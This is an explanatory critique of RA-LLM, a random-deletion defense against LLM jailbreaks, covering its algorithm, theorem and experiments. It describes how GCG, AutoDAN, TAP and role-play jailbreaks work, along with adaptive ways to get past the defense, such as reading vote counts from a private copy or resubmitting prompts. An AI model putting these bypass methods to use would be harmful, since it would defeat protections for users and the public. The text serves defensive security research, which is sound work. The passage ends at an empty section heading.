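# Limitations and criticisms of RA-LLM, Bochuan Cao's defense against jailbreaks

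## How RA-LLM decides whether to answer

RA-LLM, short for "Robustly Aligned LLM", is a program that wraps a chatbot and decides whether the chatbot's reply should reach the user. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Bochuan Cao, Yuanpu Cao, Lu Lin and Jinghui Chen of Pennsylvania State University introduced it in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, posted in September 2023 and published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. RA-LLM makes many copies of a request, deletes random parts of each, and refuses the request if the model refuses too many of the shortened copies.

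### Safety training and jailbreaks

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It learns from enormous amounts of internet text, some of it harmful. Developers therefore add safety training, often based on human ratings of the model's replies, which teaches it to refuse many harmful requests. These refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and RA-LLM depends on this pattern.

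The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In one kind of jailbreak, the suffix attack, a program searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful question. It tries many replacements, keeps the ones that make the model more likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is", and repeats. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. The standard example is GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG needs access to a model's inner workings, but NIST notes that strings that work on an open model can also work on a closed one.

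Fluent jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or wrap the harmful question in a story. People write these prompts by hand and share them online, and programs can generate them too. They work because of what they mean, so no particular token has to be in an exact position.

One existing defense by 2023 was to ask a second model whether each reply was harmful. Cao and colleagues objected that these models are too sensitive to alarming keywords and flag news reports or safety warnings. They added that "harmful" doesn't cover everything a model might be trained to refuse, such as privacy violations. Their alternative uses the refusals the model already learned in safety training, so it needs no outside judge or retraining.

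### The algorithm

RA-LLM wraps an existing model, called the base model, without changing it. It relies on a refusal check, which Cao and colleagues call the alignment check function. The check searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and returns "Fail" if it finds one, meaning that the model refused, and "Pass" if it does not. The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, runs as follows.

1. The base model replies to the request exactly as the user sent it. If the refusal check finds a refusal, RA-LLM rejects the request and stops.
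2. Otherwise RA-LLM makes 20 shortened copies of the request. For each copy it picks 30% of the tokens at random and deletes them, keeping the rest in their original order.
3. The base model begins a reply to each shortened copy. RA-LLM cuts the reply off after about 10 tokens, since refusals usually show themselves at the start, and runs the refusal check on that fragment.
4. If more than 20% of the fragments are refusals, RA-LLM rejects the request. If not, the user receives the original reply from the first step, unchanged.

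The settings have names: the drop ratio p is 0.3, the number of copies n is 20 and the threshold t is 0.2. In the idealized form of the rule, RA-LLM rejects a request x when

P(the model refuses x′) > t,

where x′ is a shortened copy drawn at random from all the copies that keep a share 1 − p of the tokens. Nobody can calculate that probability directly for a request of any length. A request of 30 tokens has more than 14 million different shortened copies with nine tokens missing. So RA-LLM estimates the probability from a sample of 20, much as a pollster does.

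RA-LLM's vote is deliberately weighted toward refusal. Five refusals among the 20 copies are enough to reject a request, even if the other 15 get a compliant answer. A threshold of zero would be stricter still, because a single refusal would then be enough. Cao and colleagues use the question "Do you like apples?" to explain why they didn't set it that low.

Suppose the base model answers "Do you like apples?" normally, so RA-LLM moves on to the shortened copies. If each word and the question mark count as one token, the question has five tokens. Thirty percent of five is 1.5, so the program has to round. If it deletes one token, most copies are still clear, such as "Do you like apples" and "you like apples?" But on average one copy in five loses its verb and becomes "Do you apples?", and the model may apologize that it cannot answer. The refusal check only matches phrases, so it cannot distinguish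 this apology from a refusal to help with a crime. With a threshold of zero, one such apology would be enough for RA-LLM to reject the question.

With a threshold of 0.2, the question has a better chance of being answered, but how much better depends on which part of the paper one follows. On average, four out of 20 copies will lack the verb. Algorithm 1 rejects a request only if the share of refusals exceeds 0.2, which for 20 copies means at least five. In Appendix H, however, Cao and colleagues describe a shortcut that ends the vote once its outcome is certain, and in their worked example RA-LLM rejects a request at 0.2 × 20 = 4 refusals. In the same example, it accepts a request once 17 copies have drawn no refusal, because the remaining three could not bring the count to four. With a limit of five, 16 copies without a refusal would have been enough.

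Near the threshold, a difference of one refusal changes many decisions. If every verbless copy of the apple question were refused and no other copy was, RA-LLM would reject the question 59% of the time with a limit of four refusals and 37% of the time with a limit of five. For a longer request with a 10% chance of a refusal on each copy, the figures are 13% and 4%. The paper's experimental settings, n = 20 and t = 0.2, are compatible with both limits, so anyone who rebuilds RA-LLM from the description has to choose between them.

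Sampling also makes the decision partly random. If a jailbreak's shortened copies draw refusals 30% of the time, RA-LLM should always reject it under the idealized rule. But with 20 copies and rejection at five or more refusals, the jailbreak gets through in roughly one attempt out of four, and a user who sends it again gets a new random set of copies.

RA-LLM is closely related to SmoothLLM, another defense that makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt. Both are based on randomized smoothing, a technique that makes image classifiers and similar systems harder to fool by running them on many noisy versions of the same input. According to NIST, SmoothLLM combines the replies to the altered prompts, which requires extra queries and may lower the quality of the answer. RA-LLM also requires extra queries, but it uses the shortened copies only for the vote, so a user whose request passes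 gets the same answer as without the defense.

### Why deleting tokens should expose a jailbreak

RA-LLM relies on Cao and colleagues' observation that computed attack strings are "usually sensitive to small perturbations". A program like GCG tunes the tokens together, so the string barely works unless it is intact. Randomly deleting 30% of the prompt removes an average of six tokens from a 20-token string. The harmful question also loses words but remains recognizable, and without a working attack string, the base model refuses. A harmless question with words missing usually stays harmless, and the model mostly still answers it.

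Examples in the paper show that deleting tokens blocks a jailbreak in some copies of a request but not in others. In one example, a request for bomb-making instructions carries a GCG string. The model refuses a shortened copy that has lost the word "explosive" and part of the string, but starts to comply with another copy that has lost different tokens. In a second example, a request for a website that promotes racism loses the word "website" in one copy, and the model still refuses. The threshold is set low so that deletion only has to work for about a quarter of the copies.

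The explanation is much less convincing for fluent jailbreaks. A long role-play prompt repeats its instructions in several forms, so a reader, and presumably a model, can follow it easily with a third of the words missing. Cao and colleagues print two shortened copies of one such prompt along with the model's replies. One reply is a vague statement about being a language model, and the other is a list of steps toward the harmful goal. Neither opens with a stock apology. Two copies prove little about a vote of 20, but they are odd examples to offer in support of the mechanism. If RA-LLM stops role-play prompts, it must do so for some reason other than the fragility of a computed string. Deletion may sometimes remove the instructions that maintain the role, or the order never to refuse.

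The method also depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with a harmful question and inserts adversarial text before, after or within it, leaving the question itself in the prompt. They also assume that the base model would usually refuse the question if it arrived alone. Their theorem uses both assumptions, but the mechanism also depends on them, because the shortened copies help only if the model refuses them as it would refuse the original question.

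GCG fits this description exactly, and a role-play prompt with the question pasted in at the end fits it in form, but many other jailbreaks do not. NIST lists attacks that put the request into a cipher or Morse code, swap sensitive words for synonyms, cut words into pieces, or translate the whole prompt into a language that safety training covered poorly. In those cases the attacker has rewritten the harmful question, so deleting parts of the prompt can't reveal a plain version of it. The model may well respond to a shortened copy of an encoded request with a confused apology. RA-LLM would then reject the request, but for the same reason that it might reject the question about apples.

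### The results that made the case for RA-LLM

Cao and colleagues tested the defense on harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection released with GCG, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get an answer instead of a refusal. They ran GCG in two ways. The individual attack computes a string for one model and one request, while the transfer attack computes a general string meant to work across models and requests. For the handcrafted jailbreaks, they took the five prompts that users of jailbreakchat.com had voted most effective as of September 12, 2023, and combined each with 30 harmful questions, for a total of 150 prompts.

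| Attack | Base model | ASR without RA-LLM | ASR with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, individual | Vicuna-7B | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| GCG, individual | Guanaco-7B | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| GCG, transfer | Vicuna-7B | 83.3% | 11.3% |
| GCG, transfer | Guanaco-7B | 78.7% | 8.7% |
| Handcrafted | Vicuna-7B | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| Handcrafted | Guanaco-7B | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| Handcrafted | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 8.0% |

(For handcrafted prompts on the undefended Vicuna, the running text of the paper has 98.4%. No whole number of successes out of 150 gives that figure, while 148 gives 98.7%, so the table is probably right.)

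On GPT-3.5, RA-LLM cut the number of successful handcrafted prompts from 123 to 12 without changing the share of harmless questions that got an answer. In the abstract, Cao and colleagues report that success rates fell "from nearly 100% to around 10% or less" for both computed and handcrafted jailbreaks. The handcrafted results are more surprising because the fragile-string explanation fits them poorly.

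All three base models date from 2023. Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B are small open models with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the GPT-3.5 version is OpenAI's from June of that year. Jailbreaking has since become harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Current models differ widely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models in July 2026, looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompts that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their tests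 left out GCG and other methods that search against a live target, so their results are not directly comparable with those for RA-LLM. Still, most of RA-LLM's gains started from an undefended success rate close to 100%, which attackers cannot count on with every model today.

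## What the theory guarantees and what it assumes about the model

Cao and colleagues present a theorem that gives conditions under which RA-LLM must reject a jailbreak, whatever text the attacker has inserted. Such a guarantee would be valuable because defenders can't predict the next attack. But at RA-LLM's default settings, the conditions can hold only when the attacker inserts a single token, and a typical suffix attack inserts about 20.

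### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a harmful question has N tokens and that the attacker inserts a block of M tokens somewhere in it. Now replace every token in the block with a pad token, a blank filler that carries no meaning. According to Theorem 3.1, RA-LLM will reject the jailbreak if it tries enough shortened copies and two conditions hold:

N ≥ M(1 − p)/p

P(the model refuses a shortened copy of the padded question) > t + c

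The refusal probability has to exceed t + c wherever the attacker puts the block. The term c is the chance that at least one of the attacker's tokens survives the deletion:

c = 1 − C(N, K)/C(N + M, K), where K = (N + M)(1 − p)

K is the number of tokens in a shortened copy, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of shortened copies that contain only the question's own tokens. The condition on N is equivalent to N ≥ K, which ensures that such copies exist.

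To prove the theorem, Cao and colleagues compare the jailbreak with the padded question and delete the same positions from both. If the deletion removes the whole inserted block, the two shortened copies are identical, so the model treats them identically. If any part of the block survives, the copies differ, and the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the model refuses every such copy of the padded question and no such copy of the jailbreak. If c is the share of deletions that leave part of the block, the jailbreak's refusal rate can be at most c lower than the padded question's. So if the padded question's rate is above t + c, the jailbreak's rate is above t, and a large enough sample will show that it is.

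A defender could check the conditions without seeing an attack, by measuring how often the model refuses the padded question. Cao and colleagues don't report doing this for any question.

### What the conditions allow

The paper has no worked example of the formula. With the default settings, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2, c for one inserted token is 0.7, the chance that RA-LLM keeps that token. The model must then refuse more than 90% of the shortened copies of the padded question. That is demanding, though a well-trained model might manage it for a blatant request.

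The guarantee disappears if the attacker inserts two tokens. With an 18-token question, the whole prompt has 20 tokens and RA-LLM deletes six. The chance that both of the attacker's tokens are among the six is 6/20 × 5/19, or about 8%. That makes c about 0.92 and t + c about 1.12, which no probability can exceed. A longer question doesn't help, because the chance of deleting both tokens stays below 0.3², or 9%.

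Other settings don't fix the theorem's problems. With a threshold of zero, a single confused reply would be enough to reject a harmless request. Even then, for five inserted tokens and a 25-token question, the model would have to refuse more than 99.9% of the padded copies. Raising the drop ratio p doesn't help either. To cover a 20-token suffix with the threshold t at 0.2, p would have to be above about 0.92. If the question also has 20 tokens, RA-LLM could keep only two of the 40. The model would have to refuse more than 95% of these two-token fragments, and a model that did so would probably refuse almost anything.

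The length condition also excludes realistic attacks from the guarantee. At p = 0.3, the question must be at least 7/3 times as long as the inserted block, so a 20-token suffix requires a question of at least 47 tokens. The average input in Cao and colleagues' cost estimate has only about 23 tokens. A 300-token role-play prompt would require a question of at least 700 tokens.

### Why RA-LLM can work without the guarantee

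RA-LLM may still work against longer insertions, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof relies only on copies from which all of the attacker's tokens have been deleted. For a 20-token question with a 20-token suffix, there are no such copies, because RA-LLM deletes only 12 of the 40 tokens. Yet it rejected the great majority of GCG prompts in the tests on Vicuna, and most of those rejections must have come from copies in which a damaged suffix no longer worked. RA-LLM's measured success against GCG therefore depends on the suffixes being fragile, a property the theorem doesn't use.

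A stronger guarantee needs a further assumption about the model, not just a better proof. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derived a bound of the same form for defenses that mask each token independently with probability β. If the attacker changes d tokens, a safety detector's average score can fall by as much as 1 − β^d. With β = 0.3 and two changed tokens, that is 0.91, almost the same loss as in the RA-LLM example. They also proved that this bound is the best possible if only the detector's average score on the original prompt is known, because some possible detector would lose that much. With a different kind of noise, which replaces tokens with random ones, they certified a detector built on Llama 3 8B against an average of 6.41 changed tokens in a suffix, which is much better than one token but still well short of 20.

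The natural assumption to add is that attacks are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) assumed in *SmoothLLM* that a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed, and used this to derive a formula for the chance that their defense succeeds. They had some evidence for the assumption, since changing 10% of the characters in GCG strings could push the attack's success rate below 1%. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the strict assumption rarely holds. They tested GCG and PAIR, an attack that produces fluent jailbreaks, and success rates declined gradually as they changed more characters instead of dropping to zero. In one of their fits for GCG on Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes. PAIR would need more changes than GCG to fall to the same success rate, as one would expect of fluent text.

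A different kind of defense can provide a guarantee for realistic suffixes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, which systematically deletes up to a set number of tokens and runs a separate safety filter on each resulting version. For any suffix within that limit, one version is exactly the original harmful question, so the defense rejects the prompt if the filter flags that question. On AdvBench, a filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of the harmful prompts, so the guarantee covers those 92%. Erase-and-check needs an outside filter, which Cao and colleagues set out to avoid.

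### Chance in a vote of 20

The theorem also requires a "sufficiently large" number of copies, and 20 is not large. The theorem covers only the case of a single inserted token. In that case, if the model refuses 95% of the padded copies, the theorem guarantees that it refuses at least 25% of the jailbreak's copies, which is above the threshold. But if the true rate is exactly 25%, a vote of 20 copies still lets the jailbreak through 41% of the time.

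The table applies the same arithmetic, the binomial distribution, to other refusal rates, using the rule in Algorithm 1 (more than 20% refusals).

| Chance that the model refuses each copy | Chance of rejection with 20 copies | Chance of rejection with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 44% |
| 25% | 59% | 85% |
| 30% | 76% | 98% |
| 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |

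The defense may refuse harmless requests if missing words confuse the model fairly often. If this happens 5% of the time, the user will hardly ever notice, but at 20%, the rate in the apple example, the user may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

Attackers benefit from the same randomness. If an attacker sends a jailbreak with a 30% refusal rate five times and the base model complies with the full prompt each time, the chance that RA-LLM answers at least once is 74%. With a hundred copies, RA-LLM would judge most of these cases correctly, but it would have to query the model five times as often. Even then, it would reject a request with a refusal rate of exactly 20% close to half the time.

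### What the base model has to do

RA-LLM can only count refusals that the base model produces. To stop a jailbreak, the model has to refuse the plain question, keep refusing it when words are missing, and phrase the refusal in terms the refusal check recognizes. Partial failures on these conditions compound, so if the model refuses 60% of a jailbreak's copies but only half of those refusals contain a listed phrase, RA-LLM counts refusals on 30% of the copies, and the jailbreak passes 24% of the time.

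A model can fail to refuse a disguised request even before RA-LLM deletes any of its text. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained either to comply or to refuse. When they asked in neutral technical language for figures on igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 answered in full. When they asked for the same information more bluntly, it refused. The neutral version has no inserted block of text for RA-LLM to break, so the model would probably comply with the shortened copies too, and RA-LLM would release the answer.

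Deletion can also remove the words that would have made the model refuse. If a request is harmful because of one token, that token survives in 70% of the copies, well above the threshold. But if the model recognizes the harm only when five particular tokens are all present, all five survive in only about 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the copies of a long prompt, which is below the threshold. The openly harmful questions in AdvBench are unlikely to depend on so many tokens, but a request that is dangerous only because several ordinary details combine might.

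The wording of refusals has become less predictable since Cao and colleagues designed their check. Yuan and colleagues developed a training method called safe completion, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025. A model trained this way can answer in full, give a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. In a controlled experiment, the training raised the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. The trained model offered cautions, alternatives and safe information where the comparison model tended to refuse flatly.

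This would probably undermine the refusal check. Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets full harmful instructions when intact, but its shortened copies get safe overviews that don't begin with an apology. The check would count every overview as an answer, so RA-LLM would release the harmful reply even though the model had handled all 20 copies safely. Models such as o3 and GPT-5 also reason before they reply, so the first ten tokens of output may not include any of the reply.

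How much this matters depends on the request. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, and RA-LLM handles those requests best. The sample GPT-5 reply that Yuan and colleagues print opens with "Sorry—I can't help", which matches neither of the phrases Cao and colleagues quote when they describe the check, "I can not" and "I'm sorry". A longer list of apologies would catch that reply, but no such list would catch a partial answer that doesn't contain an apology.

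### The case for relying on the model

Cao and colleagues present RA-LLM's dependence on the base model as a strength, and they are right that the method needs no outside detector and reinforces every kind of refusal the model has learned. But RA-LLM never checks whether the reply it releases is harmful, so it can't catch a dangerous answer to a question that the model failed to recognize as dangerous. A detector that reads the reply might catch it.

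In Appendix I, Cao and colleagues suggest that developers could fix the phrase-matching problem by training the model to begin every reply to a malicious request with a special token. The refusal check would look for that token instead of an apology, so it could distinguish a safety refusal from a confused reply to "Do you apples?" The check would also need only one output token per copy. They left the idea to future work because of limited resources.

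Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built something very similar in *Refusal Tokens*, though not for RA-LLM. They trained Llama 3 8B to start each reply with a token that marks it as a refusal or a response. Another version used five refusal tokens, each for a different reason to refuse. One was for safety and another for incomplete questions, which is roughly the distinction RA-LLM needs. The model assigns each token a probability, so an operator can make refusals more or less frequent without retraining. However, they caution that the link between the token and an actual refusal "is not guaranteed".

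A refusal token would also require retraining the model, and RA-LLM would lose some of its appeal because it now works on an existing model without any retraining. The token would only make refusals easier to count. The model would still have to recognize the harmful question with almost a third of the prompt missing.

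## What the authors' own experiments show

Because the theorem covers almost no realistic attack, the case for RA-LLM rests on experiments. In the main results, the defense cuts attack success rates to around 10% for GCG and handcrafted prompts. Cao and colleagues also measured how much extra computation it needs, how often it refuses harmless questions, and how well it resists fluent machine-written jailbreaks and attackers who know how it works. Those results are more mixed, and many appear only in the appendices.

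### Running time

Cao and colleagues timed RA-LLM on 150 attack prompts, using one graphics card and allowing normal replies of up to 1,000 tokens.

| Average time per prompt | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reply | 20.97 s | 30.36 s |
| Added by RA-LLM | 3.93 s (19%) | 3.76 s (12%) |
| Added if all 20 copies run | 9.26 s (44%) | 12.84 s (42%) |

The main text reports less than 20% added time, which is accurate for these prompts. But RA-LLM judges attacks faster than other requests, because early refusals end the vote before all 20 copies have run. The last two rows of the table suggest that the average attack prompt needed eight or nine copies on Vicuna and about six on Guanaco.

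Harmless requests take longer, because RA-LLM must check at least 16 or 17 copies of a request before accepting it. If each copy takes as long as in the test, the check adds seven or eight seconds on Vicuna and ten or eleven on Guanaco, roughly 35% of the normal time. Most requests to an ordinary chatbot are harmless, so this figure is more useful to an operator than the 12% or 19%. The percentage would be higher for questions with short answers, because the vote takes the same time however long the answer is.

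RA-LLM is still much faster than having Vicuna judge its own replies, which added 49 seconds. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts whose wording is statistically improbable, added only 1.45 seconds. The filter blocked every GCG prompt on Vicuna but let every handcrafted jailbreak through. RA-LLM takes longer than the filter, but it also offers protection against readable prompts like these.

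### Price per request

A developer who reaches a model through a paid service pays for each token that the model reads or writes. Cao and colleagues estimate the added cost of a full vote, as a multiple of the normal cost, with this formula:

added cost / normal cost = n × [(1 − p) × I × a + 10 × b] / (I × a + O × b)

I and O are the numbers of tokens in the request and the reply, and a and b are the prices of an input and an output token. The 10 is the length of each fragment the refusal check reads.

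In Cao and colleagues' data, the average request had 22.58 tokens and the average reply 275.25. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, so a normal exchange cost about 1.7 cents and the 20 copies added about 2.1 cents. The added cost was 1.25 times the normal cost, which brought the total to 2.25 times normal. At the GPT-3.5 prices of the time, the added cost was 1.50 times the normal cost and the total 2.5 times. They consider this reasonable for the protection it provides.

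The estimate depends heavily on the request being short. If a user pastes in a document, bringing the request to 2,000 tokens, and the reply has 300, the normal exchange costs 7.8 cents at the same GPT-4 prices. RA-LLM sends the model 20 copies of 1,400 tokens each, which cost 84 cents to read, and the fragments of reply add 1.2 cents. The added cost is about 11 times the normal cost. Stopping after 16 or 17 copies would reduce that to about nine times. For still longer requests, the ratio approaches (1 − p)n, which is 14 at the default settings. Lower prices don't change the ratio unless the input price changes relative to the output price.

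Cao and colleagues answer that an operator can use fewer copies. In their tests with GCG on Vicuna, 10 or 15 copies still kept the benign answering rate (BAR), the share of harmless requests that get an answer, close to 100% and the attack success rate fairly low. Ten copies would halve the cost of the vote, but the vote would still add 5.5 times the normal cost of the 2,000-token request. A smaller vote is also noisier. If the model refuses 30% of a jailbreak's shortened copies, RA-LLM would reject the jailbreak 62% of the time with 10 copies and 76% with 20.

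### Refusals of harmless questions

Cao and colleagues measured BAR on 150 questions that people had typed into Bing. On Guanaco, BAR fell from 95.3% to 92.0%, meaning RA-LLM refused five questions the model would have answered. On Vicuna, it fell from 99.3% to 98.7%, a loss of one question. GPT-3.5 lost none, although with a sample this small, a true loss of up to about 2% could go unnoticed.

These results are good compared with the main alternative, which is to have a model judge replies for harm. When Vicuna and Guanaco judged their own replies, BAR dropped to 68.7% and 41.3%. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, BAR was 90.0% and 87.3%, and GCG's success rates were similar to those under RA-LLM. The BAR figures support Cao and colleagues' complaint that such judges are oversensitive on ordinary questions.

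But results on ordinary search questions are weak evidence of how RA-LLM treats harmless requests that sound dangerous. Deleting words could be particularly harmful for these requests. Without the word "balloons", for example, "How do I blow up balloons at school?" becomes "How do I blow up at school?", which a cautious model might well refuse. Each word is missing from about 30% of the copies. If the model refused every copy without "balloons" and answered all the others, RA-LLM would reject the question about three times in four. RA-LLM may therefore reject a request that only one word makes harmless, even if the model would answer the full question.

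Cao and colleagues report no results for RA-LLM on XSTest, a suitable test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023 for identifying exaggerated safety behavior. They do cite XSTest when they explain why language models make overcautious judges.

### Choosing the settings

Cao and colleagues also varied the three settings one at a time, using GCG prompts on Vicuna. They tried drop ratios from 0.2 to 0.4. Deleting more tokens stopped more attacks but significantly lowered BAR, because harmless questions became harder to understand.

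Raising the threshold t likewise lets through more harmless questions and more jailbreaks. Cao and colleagues suggest t = 0.35 for operators who care most about ordinary users. At that setting, Vicuna answered as many harmless questions as it did without the defense, and GCG succeeded 15.3% of the time instead of 10.7%. In a sample of 150, that amounts to one more harmless question answered and seven more successful jailbreaks.

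That is a poor trade-off for most purposes, though it might be acceptable where almost nobody attempts a jailbreak. It was also measured on the model with the least room to improve. Guanaco answered five fewer harmless questions with the defense at its default threshold, so a higher threshold might have helped it more, but the experiments on settings don't include Guanaco. They also leave out fluent jailbreaks, which got past the defense more often than GCG prompts even at t = 0.2.

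### Fluent jailbreaks

The published paper has results for two programs that write fluent jailbreaks. AutoDAN, which Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2023, starts from a handcrafted jailbreak and repeatedly mixes and alters versions of it, keeping those that work best. A variant, AutoDAN-GPT, uses a GPT model to make some of the alterations. TAP, or Tree of Attacks, which Anay Mehrotra and colleagues introduced in December 2023, uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt over several rounds.

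| Attack | Base model | ASR without RA-LLM | ASR with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-7B | 90.7% | 42.0% |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco-7B | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| AutoDAN-GPT | Vicuna-7B | 88.7% | 41.3% |
| AutoDAN-GPT | Guanaco-7B | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| TAP | Vicuna-7B | 98.0% | 16.0% |
| TAP | Guanaco-7B | 98.0% | 12.7% |

None of these results fits the abstract's claim of "around 10% or less", and the AutoDAN results on Vicuna are about four times as high. RA-LLM stopped 89% of the individual GCG prompts that worked on Vicuna, but only 54% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. The abstract dates from September 2023, before either program appeared, and Cao and colleagues left the claim unchanged when they added the new results in Appendix D. In the main text they say only that RA-LLM can "substantially diminish" these attacks, which is true but omits that two in five AutoDAN prompts still got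 through on Vicuna.

The results are consistent with RA-LLM working best against fragile attacks. On both models, individual GCG prompts got past the defense least often, followed by handcrafted prompts, TAP and AutoDAN, though some of the gaps are only a few prompts. In the most extreme case, a version of GCG that tries to make the model produce one exact harmful sentence, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to zero.

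Cao and colleagues don't explain why AutoDAN did so much better on Vicuna than on Guanaco. Vicuna may be less likely than Guanaco to refuse a role-play prompt with parts missing. AutoDAN also keeps whichever wording works best on its target, which could favor prompts with redundant instructions.

The attack success rates may overstate the harm somewhat. Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model gives a meaningful reply without a stock refusal, and in the AutoDAN tests they generated at most 20 tokens. That is enough to show whether the model has started to comply, but not whether the full answer would have helped a criminal. The rates without the defense may be overstated for the same reason, so this doesn't explain why RA-LLM blocked a much smaller share of successful AutoDAN attacks than of successful GCG attacks.

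### Attackers who know the defense

The attackers who wrote the prompts in these tests did not know about RA-LLM. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the defense, since a defender can't count on keeping it secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defense, the most important part of any paper that proposes a defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 defenses, not including RA-LLM, with adaptive attacks. The attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

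In an early version of the paper, Cao and colleagues tested one simple adaptation and left stronger ones to future work. The published version has three tests.

**Repeating the attack string.** If the prompt contains several copies of the GCG string, deletion is less likely to damage all of them. When Cao and colleagues tried this, fewer attacks got past RA-LLM, but repetition had also made most of the attacks fail on the undefended model.

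| Repetitions | ASR without RA-LLM | ASR with RA-LLM | Share of working attacks that pass RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 31% | 3% | 10% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, barely changes apart from a rise at three repetitions that may be chance. RA-LLM was about as effective against the repeated strings as against the originals, and the success rates fell because repetition weakened the attack itself. GCG had tuned each string to work once, in one place, and a serious adaptation would have tuned it to work when repeated.

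Cao and colleagues next ran AutoDAN and TAP with RA-LLM as the target, so that the programs could search for prompts that got past it. Both had a success rate of 0%.

The adaptive attack's success rate of zero looks like the strongest result in the paper, but it can't measure how secure RA-LLM is. AutoDAN prompts written for undefended Vicuna had passed the defense 42.0% of the time, and on Guanaco the figure was 16.7%. An attacker who knows about RA-LLM can still send those prompts, so a rate of zero means that the adaptive attack's search failed. For this reason Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to verify that "adaptive attacks perform better than any other".

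Cao and colleagues plausibly attribute the failure to RA-LLM's fixed apology. Every rejected prompt gets the same one, so the search programs get no signal about which prompts came closer to succeeding. Some defenses for image classifiers similarly hid the signal that attack programs follow without removing the inputs that fooled the classifier. The fixed apology would hinder a real attacker who can see only RA-LLM's final output. But Vicuna and Guanaco are open models and the algorithm is public, so an attacker could run a private copy and see how many of the 20 votes were refusals, which is a much more informative signal.

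*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes catching such failures by running the same attack on a version of the defense built to be vulnerable. If the attack finds nothing there, its failure against the real defense is weak evidence that the defense works. Testing RA-LLM's adaptive search this way does not require a weakened version, because the earlier AutoDAN results already prove that working jailbreaks exist, and the search found none of them.

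**Optimizing under random deletion.** The remaining test adapted GCG, which improves its string using gradients, calculations of how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. RA-LLM's random deletions and yes-or-no vote don't provide usable gradients, but an attacker can instead optimize the string for its average effect over many random deletions, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Cao and colleagues deleted 30% of the tokens at the start of each optimization and optimized the rest. The loss, which measures how far GCG is from its goal, stayed near its starting value, and the search never converged. They give no success rate.

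Cao and colleagues explain GCG's failure against RA-LLM partly by noting that a successful prompt has to work both intact and with almost a third of its tokens missing. This is harder than fooling the model once, and it is a real strength of the defense. They also note that GCG keeps the best string from each round, but the next random deletion can change which string is best. That problem may come from how they tested the attack, because they describe using one deletion at a time, and a single deletion gives a noisy estimate of the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging over the randomness and also checking that the attack works when the randomness is fixed. The second check would have shown whether random deletion was what stopped GCG, but the RA-LLM paper doesn't include it.

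Cao and colleagues considered optimizing against the vote itself but decided that it would take too much computation, about 20 times as much per step. GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, according to Nasr and colleagues, so the total would rise from about 256,000 queries to about five million. That is a lot for an academic experiment, but a determined attacker could manage it on a model with 7 billion parameters. None of the three tests included jailbreaks written by a person with RA-LLM in mind, though these would have required very few resources.

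### Limitations that the authors concede

Cao and colleagues list the loss on harmless requests as one of two limitations at the end of the published paper, citing the result on Guanaco. They suggest that a better way of choosing which tokens to delete might reduce this loss.

Cao and colleagues also have not tested very long or very short adversarial prompts, which they attribute to the limits of current jailbreak techniques. If a single inserted word were enough to make the model comply, random deletion would remove it from only about 30% of the copies. Even if the model refused all of those, the jailbreak would pass about one time in four. A very long prompt could repeat its instructions so often that deletion never removes them all, and it would also make the vote take much more computation.

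## What independent tests found

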